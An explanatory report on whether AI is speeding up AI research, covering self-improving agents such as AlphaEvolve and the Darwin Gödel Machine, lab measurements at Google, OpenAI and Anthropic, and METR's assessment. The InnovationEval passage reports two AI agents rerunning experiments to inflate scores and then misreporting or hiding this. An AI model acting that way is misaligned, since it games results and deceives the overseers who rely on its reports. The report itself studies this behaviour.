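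| Running the experiment | Mostly AI, once people have specified the experiment |
| Judging the result | AI grades many outputs, and people decide which findings to trust |
| The large training run | People plan and oversee it, and agents help to monitor it |
| Evaluation | AI grades many answers, and people decide what to test and what the results mean |
| Release | People |

Coding has moved furthest toward automation. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

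AI is also very good at running experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

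The evidence about choosing what to try next is weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. Anthropic picked moments when people had done badly, so these results do not mean the model has better judgement than its researchers. The rise of 13 percentage points in five months is more informative, since the models faced the same moments.

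People still handled the first and last steps of the process. In August, Axios likewise noted in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* that people still choose research goals, validate results and oversee the infrastructure that trains the largest models.

### From tool to closed loop

Researchers have several ways of ranking AI's part in this work. Toner and colleagues rank the tasks by sophistication, from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy. Anthropic describes its history as a series of stages, the last of which, still in the future, is models that build and train their successors. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, also ask who checks each improvement. A person may review every change, or an automatic test may do the checking while people audit the outcome, or nobody may be involved at all.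 Combining these rankings gives a ladder with five rungs:

1. AI is a tool for engineers, who direct the work and review the results.
2. AI optimises single components, such as a circuit or a piece of training code. People choose the component and decide how to score it.
3. AI runs whole experiments. People choose the question, and AI designs the experiments, carries them out and interprets them.
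4. AI chooses research directions, including which questions are worth a laboratory's computing power.
5. AI runs a closed loop without people. It designs, trains and judges its successor, which then does the same.

Soft self-improvement, as Hassabis described it to Axios, belongs on the lowest rung, but such work can still contribute directly to the next model. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a leading AI company said he had used internal AI tools to make about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone.

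His description was modest, because his own laboratory had announced a system for optimising single components a year earlier. Such work also predates coding agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) mentions programs that search for better neural network designs or tune a model's training settings, and calls them weak loops of recursive improvement that are arguably already running.

In April 2026, Anthropic published an example of AI running whole experiments. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed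 every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

The agents also had far more working time than the two researchers, who together would have put in about 80 hours in an ordinary week. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells. So the result is strong evidence that agents can run a research project with a clear score, but much weaker evidence that they can produce findings a laboratory can use.

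Nobody has comparable evidence for the top two rungs, having research ideas and setting strategy. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for either, and warned that outsiders may see little sign of progress there until shortly before full automation. Anthropic thinks the gap may matter less than it seems, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while brilliant new ideas come years apart. But that process still requires someone to decide what to scale up and to notice what has broken.

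### One term for several rungs

People often use the term "recursive self-improvement" for different levels of self-improvement. Axios used it in three ways in 2026. In January, *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (Axios, 2026) applied it to models that keep learning after their makers finish training them, a subject Hassabis had discussed with Axios at Davos. A model could do that without helping to build a successor. Axios's interview with Hassabis in May and its August article used two other definitions. The table compares these with Anthropic's definition and with the one in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), for which Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues built an agent whose code improves over many rounds.

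| Source | What the term means | Lowest rung that could qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, January | Models keep learning after training | Not on the ladder |
| Axios, May | AI materially accelerates its own development | AI as a tool, if the effect is large enough |
| Srikanth and colleagues, September | Each accepted rewrite of an agent becomes the agent that the next round edits | AI optimising single components |
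| Axios, August | AI repeatedly helps to build stronger successors with minimal human guidance | AI choosing research directions |
| Anthropic | AI designs and develops its successor fully autonomously | The closed loop |

Two laboratories doing identical work could therefore disagree about whether they had achieved recursive self-improvement, and both be right by their own definitions. Hassabis's remark that the leading laboratories are focused on recursive self-improvement could likewise mean that they all want better coding agents, which is obvious from their products, or that they are all trying to remove people from the process, which would be much bigger news.

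### AlphaEvolve

The clearest case between a tool and a closed loop comes from Hassabis's own laboratory. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a coding agent that improves algorithms by a process similar to natural selection. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. A programmer gives AlphaEvolve instructions, a first version of the program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any version automatically.
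2. AlphaEvolve takes earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt for Gemini models.
3. The models propose changes. The faster model, Gemini Flash, produces many ideas, and the stronger one, Gemini Pro, produces fewer but better ones.
4. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs.
5. The best correct programs go into the database, and the cycle begins again.

AlphaEvolve also keeps a variety of programs, for example by letting groups of them evolve separately. If it kept only the single best program, the search could get stuck on an idea that works fairly well but doesn't lead to better ones.

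In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had improved Google's computing systems. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which had been recovering an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity for over a year. It removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a future Google AI chip. It also made an important kernel, a small routine that the chips run constantly, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

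AlphaEvolve made the routine 23% faster, which cut its running time by about 19%. Total training time fell by only 1%, so the routine must have accounted for only about a twentieth of it. AlphaEvolve can therefore greatly improve one part of training with little effect on the whole.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it had sped up the training of the models it depends on. This feedback loop is real but very weak. A training run that took 100 days would now take 99, and the finished model would be no better at finding faster kernels unless Google used the extra day for more training or another experiment. The time saved for engineers may matter more, because Google DeepMind said optimising a kernel had gone from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

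Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a 7 May update, describes a system that had moved from trials into regular use. Google's chip designers were using it for the next generation of AI chips, and had put one of its circuit designs, which Jeff Dean called counterintuitive, directly into the silicon. In two days it found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a job that had taken people months. It also reduced unnecessary writing of data in Spanner, Google's database system, by 20%. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

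These examples are good evidence that AlphaEvolve is useful for many components, but weaker evidence that the feedback loop is getting stronger, since the update has no new figure for Gemini's training time. Google also chose which successes to publish, and it now sells access to AlphaEvolve.

### Why AlphaEvolve needs a score

AlphaEvolve tries a great many programs, most of which are no better than the ones before. A person could not compare them all, so a computer has to do it quickly and with little compute. This is easy for a kernel, because the evaluator can run the new version, check that its answers are correct and measure how long it takes.

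The score also has to reward what people want, because the search will find any gap between the two. If a score rewarded speed without checking that the answers were correct, the winning program could be one that did nothing. Google DeepMind said in its 2025 announcement that it could set up most of its experiments on more than 50 mathematical problems in hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which observed experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that although the search was automatic, the experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which scores would lead it to valid solutions.

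A research direction is much harder to score. Suppose a laboratory wanted AlphaEvolve to find a training method that gives models better scientific judgement. To score one candidate properly, the laboratory would have to train a large model with that method and then watch the model do research for months. It could test candidates on small models instead, but a method that performs best on small models may fail on large ones.

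Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in their survey, which ranks ways of checking an improvement by reliability, from formal proof down to a model's opinion of its own work. The strongest demonstrations of self-improvement use checks near the top of that ranking. Without outside feedback, models often cannot find errors in their own reasoning and may make a correct answer worse.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

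Some systems apply this kind of search to their own code. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change will help. In practice, nobody can prove this for most changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

Their system began with one simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, an agent read records of its own attempts at coding tasks, suggested a new feature for itself and added it to its own code. The system tested the new agent and kept it if it could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. Some of the best agents descended from agents with mediocre scores.

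After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. Memorised answers can't easily explain the rise, because the agent ran on the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at the start and at the end. The agents improved only their harness, for instance by adding ways to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

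Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the recursion mattered. In a comparison run, the original agent did all the rewriting, so improved agents never used their new abilities to build the next version. The gains soon tapered off. This is direct evidence that better agents made better improvements, though the starting agent was primitive and had plenty of easy improvements left.

Srikanth and colleagues built AIDE², an agent that began from a stronger position and optimises code for AI research. In an eight-day run, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Each version had the same budget, so none could score higher just by using more computing power. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' version on four benchmarks not used in the run,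 including one on weather forecasting.

But in that run, AIDE² improved the code by having the engineers' agent do all the rewriting, rather than handing that job to the new versions. When Srikanth and colleagues let one of the new agents do the rewriting, it also found improvements, but they could not tell whether it was better at this than the engineers' agent. *ReSI* (2026) cites a stricter definition by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, under which each new version must be better at optimising the versions after it. AIDE² has not yet met that definition, though the Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer.

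In both systems, people wrote the rules for choosing which agents to keep or develop further, and the agents could not change those rules. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), newer systems such as Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group, so an agent that programs poorly can still be valuable if its descendants do well.

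These agents can run for days without a person, but they belong with AlphaEvolve on the second rung because they improve only one component of AI and people decide what counts as better. The model inside them never changes, though a better harness helps it use the abilities it already has. The benefit can be large and can carry over to a newer model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was newer, scored 19% in Zhang and colleagues' original agent and 59.5% in the improved one.

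Training a better model changes the abilities themselves, but it is far slower and more expensive to repeat. The Darwin Gödel Machine could test 80 versions of its harness in about two weeks. No laboratory can train 80 of its largest models in that time to compare them. Zhang and colleagues hoped that agents would eventually rewrite the code that trains their own model, but left this to future work because it would require so much computing.

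## Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

A laboratory can automate many steps of AI research without finishing its next model any sooner. If agents write the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day, but the experiment then waits a week for available chips, the research as a whole hardly speeds up. To find out whether AI is speeding up AI research, researchers have to measure end-to-end acceleration, a faster rate of overall AI progress, as well as the speed of single tasks.

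By the end of November 2026, the published evidence about three leading laboratories was mixed. Google reported no significant acceleration. OpenAI described a widespread impression among its staff that agents were "meaningfully accelerating" research, but in September it gave no estimate of the overall pace. METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

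### Google's General Capability Index

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which covers the first of the Gemini 4 models, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that some components of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

Google tracks overall progress with a General Capability Index, which combines each model's benchmark results into a single score. The index reportedly covers 123 models and 92 benchmarks, and scores have risen steadily by about 0.1 points a month. If AI were making research much faster, the monthly gains should have started to grow.

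A combined index is useful because no single benchmark lasts long. Old ones become too easy and new ones start out too hard, so a model from 2024 and a model from 2026 may have few informative tests in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a public index from Epoch AI, deals with this by estimating a capability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark at the same time:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

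Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. Equal increases in C multiply the odds of success by the same factor. If Google's index works similarly, a straight line on it already represents compounding improvement, and "no acceleration" means the improvement compounds at the same rate as before.

### Three months ahead of the line

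Argon scored above the trend. Gemini 3.8 Flash reportedly scored 2.9 in September, and Argon scored 3.3 soon after. The trend is 0.1 points a month, so the 0.4-point gap equals four months of ordinary progress. If the two models were about a month apart, Argon was about three months ahead of the trend.

Google credited this to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The explanation is plausible, partly because the two models belong to different classes. Flash models are Google's smaller and cheaper ones. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) notes that Argon was Google's first proprietary model above the Flash class in more than seven months. On the Artificial Analysis index, which uses a different scale from Google's, Argon scored 12 points higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash and 23 higher than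 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the previous larger model. Some of Argon's lead over the trend may therefore come from comparing a large model with a small one.

Google was also catching up. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Argon scored 166 on the ECI, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and just behind two other models. That was the closest Google had been to the lead since February. A laboratory that has fallen behind can improve quickly by adopting methods its rivals have shown to work, without any help from its own AI.

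So Argon's high score is weak evidence that research has accelerated, and the straight line before it is weak evidence against a modest acceleration. If AI made Google's research 20% faster, scores would rise by 0.12 points a month instead of 0.1. After six months, the models would be 0.12 points above the old trend, less than a third of the gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Argon. A change that small would be very hard to see among models that differ in size and purpose. Doubling the rate would add 0.6 points in the same period, which Google would almost certainly notice.

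Scores could also rise at a steady rate even if AI were speeding up research. If progress is getting harder, scores might have risen by only 0.08 points a month without coding agents, in which case AI would be making progress 25% faster. The index reflects the effect of AI tools with a delay, because much of the research behind a model released in October took place months earlier, with weaker agents.

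Whether progress appears to have sped up also depends on the measure used. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability. In three, progress was roughly two to three times as fast among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as among earlier models. The fourth, based on a set of machine learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. AI did not necessarily cause the acceleration in the other three. At about the same time, laboratories had begun to use more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and more computing power per answer, and people could have come up with both changes without AI's help.

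### Who steers the code?

Google's second finding, that people remain involved, is based partly on counts of code changes. Decrypt reported that about 88% of changes still needed a human to steer them or contribute. That percentage could refer to all code changes or only to those made by agents.

The 88% figure probably refers to all changes. Agents' share of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code, rose from 7.5% to 11.9%, leaving 88.1%. If the figure instead refers only to agents' changes, people helped with 88% of those, and agents worked alone on only 1.4% of all changes. That is possible, but the match with 88.1% would then be a coincidence.

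The share of code changes at Google with heavy AI input rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, according to company figures reported in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). This is consistent with the earlier figure if most changes involve both AI and a person. If every change an agent made also counts as having heavy AI input, about 79% of all changes had heavy AI input and still needed a person. This is soft self-improvement in Hassabis's sense, and by September it was the usual way to write software at Google.

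Agents' share of changes grew by more than half, from a low base, while heavy AI input became nearly universal, at 91%. Heavy input can't rise much further, so any large future change in these figures will have to come from agents that need less steering.

The report also draws on Google RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, and on a survey of research leaders. Google RE-Bench shares its name with a benchmark that METR published in 2024, which gave people and agents the same machine learning problems, such as speeding up training code. In METR's early tests, agents beat human experts when both had two hours and lost when both had much longer. Benchmarks like this can show that an agent can do part of a researcher's job, but not whether that part was holding up the research or whether a laboratory has changed how it works.

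A survey of research leaders can cover what a benchmark leaves out, because they know what is holding up their projects. But people are poor judges of their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Leaders also have to judge other people's speed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used as evidence about its own AI R&D and concluded that it was little help in assessing the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing could have influenced the answers. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration well before full automation. Google's survey deserves the same caution, whatever its results.

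### What Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times

On 29 November the Financial Times published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had run Google DeepMind since August. According to Faisal's account of the interview, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. His claim sounds like the opposite of what Google had reported a month earlier.

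The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is the newspaper's summary, and the interview doesn't quote Kavukcuoglu using it. He gave no figure for how much AI had helped, and he said Google would never completely give up human oversight of the process. Social media posts soon went much further, and some announced that DeepMind had "cracked" self-improving AI. A fact-check of eight such claims found that the interview supported only three.

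Much of the apparent conflict comes from the definition. Faisal's definition covers AI that helps researchers design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find bugs. This is recursive self-improvement in the loosest sense, and people can direct all of it. On a DeepMind podcast earlier in November, Kavukcuoglu had said that agents controlled only part of the computing power used to train the next Gemini generation, and that people still decided the direction.

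AI can also be a major factor in a laboratory's gains even when progress is no faster than before. If AI kept Google's index rising by 0.1 points a month when it would otherwise have slowed to 0.08, Kavukcuoglu could correctly give AI much of the credit even though the safety report found no acceleration.

The two statements also cover different models. The October report is about Argon, which Google began giving to selected users at the end of September. Kavukcuoglu was discussing the whole series, which by 18 November also included Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Carbon scored nine points more than Argon on the Artificial Analysis index only four weeks later (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026). AI may have contributed more to the later models than to Argon, although two months is a short time for a laboratory to greatly change how it works, and Google would have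 been developing several of these models at once.

Google attributed Argon's high score to computing power and investment, while Kavukcuoglu gave AI a large share of the credit for a series that includes Argon. All three could have contributed, but "major factor" is hard to reconcile with "no significant acceleration" unless AI was mainly maintaining an existing pace.

Google also had reasons to emphasise different things in the two settings. A safety report that found rapid acceleration would raise questions about whether the company should slow down or add safeguards. A chief executive talking to a financial newspaper has to consider investors. Alphabet planned to spend nearly $205 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and in October worries about that spending cut its market value by about half a trillion dollars in a day. The October report is still the better evidence because, unlike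 the interview, it is based on measurements. Google could settle much of the question by publishing the General Capability Index scores of the three later models.

### Agent hours at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more than Google about what its agents do. In a 6 September report, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

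In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than people worked. OpenAI counts a workday as eight hours, so the August figure is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher at work.

This doesn't mean OpenAI has the equivalent of three extra researchers for each one it employs. An agent can write a program far faster than a person, but it can also spend all night on an idea that a good researcher would drop in ten minutes. Use is also uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

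The number of experiments researchers run is a closer measure of research progress than their use of agents. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025, and it rose along with the use of Codex, the company's coding agent. But OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot over that period. A researcher with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments without an agent, so the record doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI.

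OpenAI's most persuasive evidence may be a drop in requests for technical help from colleagues. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts also fell in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people. Probably nobody was trying to change these numbers, and they reflect a real delay, because a researcher with a broken experiment can't make progress until someone fixes it.

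OpenAI sorted the tokens from researchers' agents into six kinds of work that Epoch AI had defined: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. In January, researchers used agents mostly for code. By August, use had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what agents wrote. Token counts probably understate planning, since the decision to cancel a project takes far fewer words than the code for it. Still, the pattern matches OpenAI's statement that people set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

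OpenAI expected overall progress to rise less than these measures, because the work that agents can't do takes up a growing share of researchers' time. In its November edition, OpenAI sorted its evidence into inputs (such as agent use relative to the cost of human labour), process (such as how researchers view AI) and outputs (including its own version of the capabilities index). The division is helpful because the 3.1 workdays are an input, which a company could raise just by leaving more agents running.

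### From eight times the code to twice the research

The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this increase was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity over quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the true gain using standard economic models. Assuming that a line of new code was as useful and concise as one written before 2025, Kwa (2026) found that every model implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

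A simple model, not necessarily one of Kwa's, is enough to see why the assumption about code matters so much. Suppose research output depends on code and on all other work, such as thinking and analysis:

output = code^s × other work^(1−s)

Here s is the weight of code in research. If s is one third and other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^(1/3), or 2. But if AI uses twice as many lines as a person to do the same job, the amount of useful code has only quadrupled, and output rises by a factor of about 1.6. Code that nobody needed would lower the estimate further.

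Even a correct figure for researchers' output wouldn't measure AI progress, because experiments also need chips, which coding agents don't supply. If each researcher does twice as much but the laboratory has the same computing power, progress will be less than twice as fast, unless the researchers use the chips much better.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

In an August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The report's private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly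 two" would have been more informative for the public than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR based these views on unusually deep access to Anthropic. Its team worked there from 12 August to 29 October, putting in roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

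For its main measurement, METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. It divided the rate at which scores had risen since October 2025 by the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. A ratio of 2 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

| METR's analysis | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 |
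| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also unsurprising |

The result is lower when all developers are included, which casts doubt on the headline figure. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do, so that a comparison based on the whole industry understates its progress. The first explanation would weaken the headline figure and the second would support it, but there isn't enough public data to tell which is right.

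Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that once internal models are on the chart, one can no longer argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate, as one could from public models alone. A laboratory's researchers use its newest models before they are released, so an outsider who watches only releases will notice an acceleration late.

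The estimate applies to well-specified tasks that benchmarks can score. News reports tended to omit this limit. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". METR's November tests of agents suggest that models are improving faster at checkable problems than at judgement. If so, Anthropic's research as a whole may have sped up by less than a factor of two.

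### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

Progress can speed up because a company hires more people, buys more chips or has a good idea. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic had attributed the advances behind Mythos Preview to human research, done when its researchers had weaker models to help them.

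If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8 times the old one. If the overall rate is instead 1.3 or 3 times the old one, the same share gives 1.2 or 2.6. Even the bottom of that range would be a real end-to-end acceleration, though only the top would be a dramatic change in the pace of research.

Readers cannot check much of this evidence themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations,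 so readers might remain unsure even if they could see it.

METR's estimate is the best available for any laboratory, because its staff saw data on unreleased models and had no product to sell. According to Mowshowitz, some of its researchers had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation. The public benchmark evidence shows with some confidence that progress is faster than before, but "twice as fast" is only the middle of a wide range.

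### Are Google and Anthropic really so different?

Some of the difference between Google's "no significant acceleration" and Anthropic's factor of two comes from how each organisation interpreted its index. METR asked how steeply Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025. Google treated Argon as a model above the trend and explained why it scored higher.

Google's numbers look different under METR's method. If Google's models were exactly on the trend in October 2025, they should have gained 1.2 points in a year, at 0.1 points a month. If Argon was 0.3 points above the line, they gained 1.5 points, or 1.25 times the expected amount. That is within METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for Anthropic, and not far below the 1.4 that METR found with all developers included. This calculation depends on a single model and an assumed starting point, so it is too weak to estimate Google's acceleration,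 but it does mean that the gap between the two companies could be much smaller than their conclusions suggest.

A real difference is also quite possible. Anthropic's business has centred on coding for longer, and its researchers had a Mythos-class model by April, when Google's best models were behind. If coding agents speed up research, the laboratory with the best ones should benefit first. A fair comparison would test both companies' models, including unreleased ones, on the same index over the same dates.

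### An outside test of a whole project

Measurements inside a company mix the work of people and AI. Epoch AI tried to isolate AI's contribution by testing whether agents could make a research discovery alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, InnovationEval, which gave agents a problem that human researchers had recently solved in a paper the models had never seen. The researchers' paper had introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

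Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time to develop a new technique that would beat SDPO, a strong existing method. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results without internet access. Sol achieved at most 35% of SDPO's improvement, and only 15% after Epoch AI allowed for the extra training time its method needed. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

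Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a higher score, despite acknowledging in their records that this would inflate the result. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol did not mention them. A researcher would have had to check all their work, losing some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

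Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still failed to match it, which suggests that carrying out a known idea was difficult too. This is evidence against the idea that the acceleration at Anthropic comes from AI making discoveries by itself. But it was only one problem, of a harder kind than most laboratories' daily work, so agents that people direct could still be producing a large speed-up.

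### Better ways to measure it

Laboratories already had benchmarks, surveys and counts of code to use as measures. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics specifically for tracking that automation. They object that benchmarks concentrate on software engineering, leave out the choice of research ideas, and don't measure how much a tool helps once people have to fit it into their work. There is even less data on the consequences of automation, such as how often an AI's mistakes get past human reviewers.

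The table lists nine of the metrics, with the effort that Chan and colleagues expect each to take.

| Metric | What it could reveal | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | Whether a company needs fewer people for the same progress | Fairly low |
| Distribution of computing power | Which kinds of work get the chips | Fairly low |
| Capital share of R&D spending | Whether money is moving from salaries to machines | Fairly low |
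| Researchers' use of time | Which work people still do themselves | Moderate |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still choose what to build | Moderate |
| Lists of what AI may do | How much agents can do without asking | Moderate |
| Incidents of AI subversion | How often agents work against their overseers | Higher |
| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | What AI adds, apart from other changes | High |
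| Reviews of past oversight | Which errors the reviewers missed | Highest |

The capital share, for example, would be hard to inflate by keeping agents busy. If AI is replacing researchers' labour, a laboratory should spend a growing share of its budget on computing rather than people. That share would also rise if chips became more expensive or the company trained larger models, so it should be read alongside figures for staff and computing power. Chan and colleagues likewise argue that no single metric in the set tracks automation perfectly, but that one can make up for another's weakness.

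They also want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research and capabilities research. If AI doubled the speed of both, safeguards could keep up with the models. But agents do best on tasks with a clear score, and success in safety is harder to measure, particularly when a model may hide its misbehaviour. A company could make the comparison by asking its safety teams and its other researchers the same survey questions, or by giving agents tasks from both kinds of work.

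Several of the metrics concern what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Agents that produce three times as much code create more to review, even if each change is as good as before. But AI can also help with the reviewing, and it leaves detailed records that people can inspect. A company that measures only speed won't know which effect is larger. OpenAI's three categories of inputs, process and outputs cover several of the proposed metrics, including how researchers use their time, and oversight would be a natural fourth.

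Secrecy is an obstacle, as Anthropic's redactions illustrate, because some of these figures would help competitors work out where a laboratory is putting its chips. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share the sensitive figures only with auditors or governments, and that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. With so few leading laboratories, a total might not hide much about any one of them, but it would let readers judge whether the industry is speeding up without having to rely on each company's choice of index.

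## What keeps AI from improving itself without people?

Coding agents already finish some parts of AI research many times faster than people do. The other parts take as long as before, so they increasingly set the pace. A formula known as Amdahl's law gives the gain when only part of a job speeds up:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the total time that the automated part used to take, and s is how many times faster that part has become. Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, four of them spent coding. If agents make the coding ten times faster, it takes 0.4 days and the whole cycle takes 6.4, so the cycle is 1.56 times as fast. Even if the agents coded instantly, the other six days would remain, and the cycle would be only 1.67 times as fast.

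The same arithmetic explains why AlphaEvolve's 23% faster routine cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. Here p is about a twentieth, so training would have been less than 6% faster even if the routine had taken no time. Some components also have a limit on how fast they can run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that runs at 50% efficiency, which can be made at most twice as fast.

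The formula also implies that the last tasks to be automated matter most. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, the whole job is 5.3 times as fast. If AI does the last tenth at that speed too, the whole job is ten times as fast. A laboratory could see modest gains for years and then a large one as the last tasks are automated.

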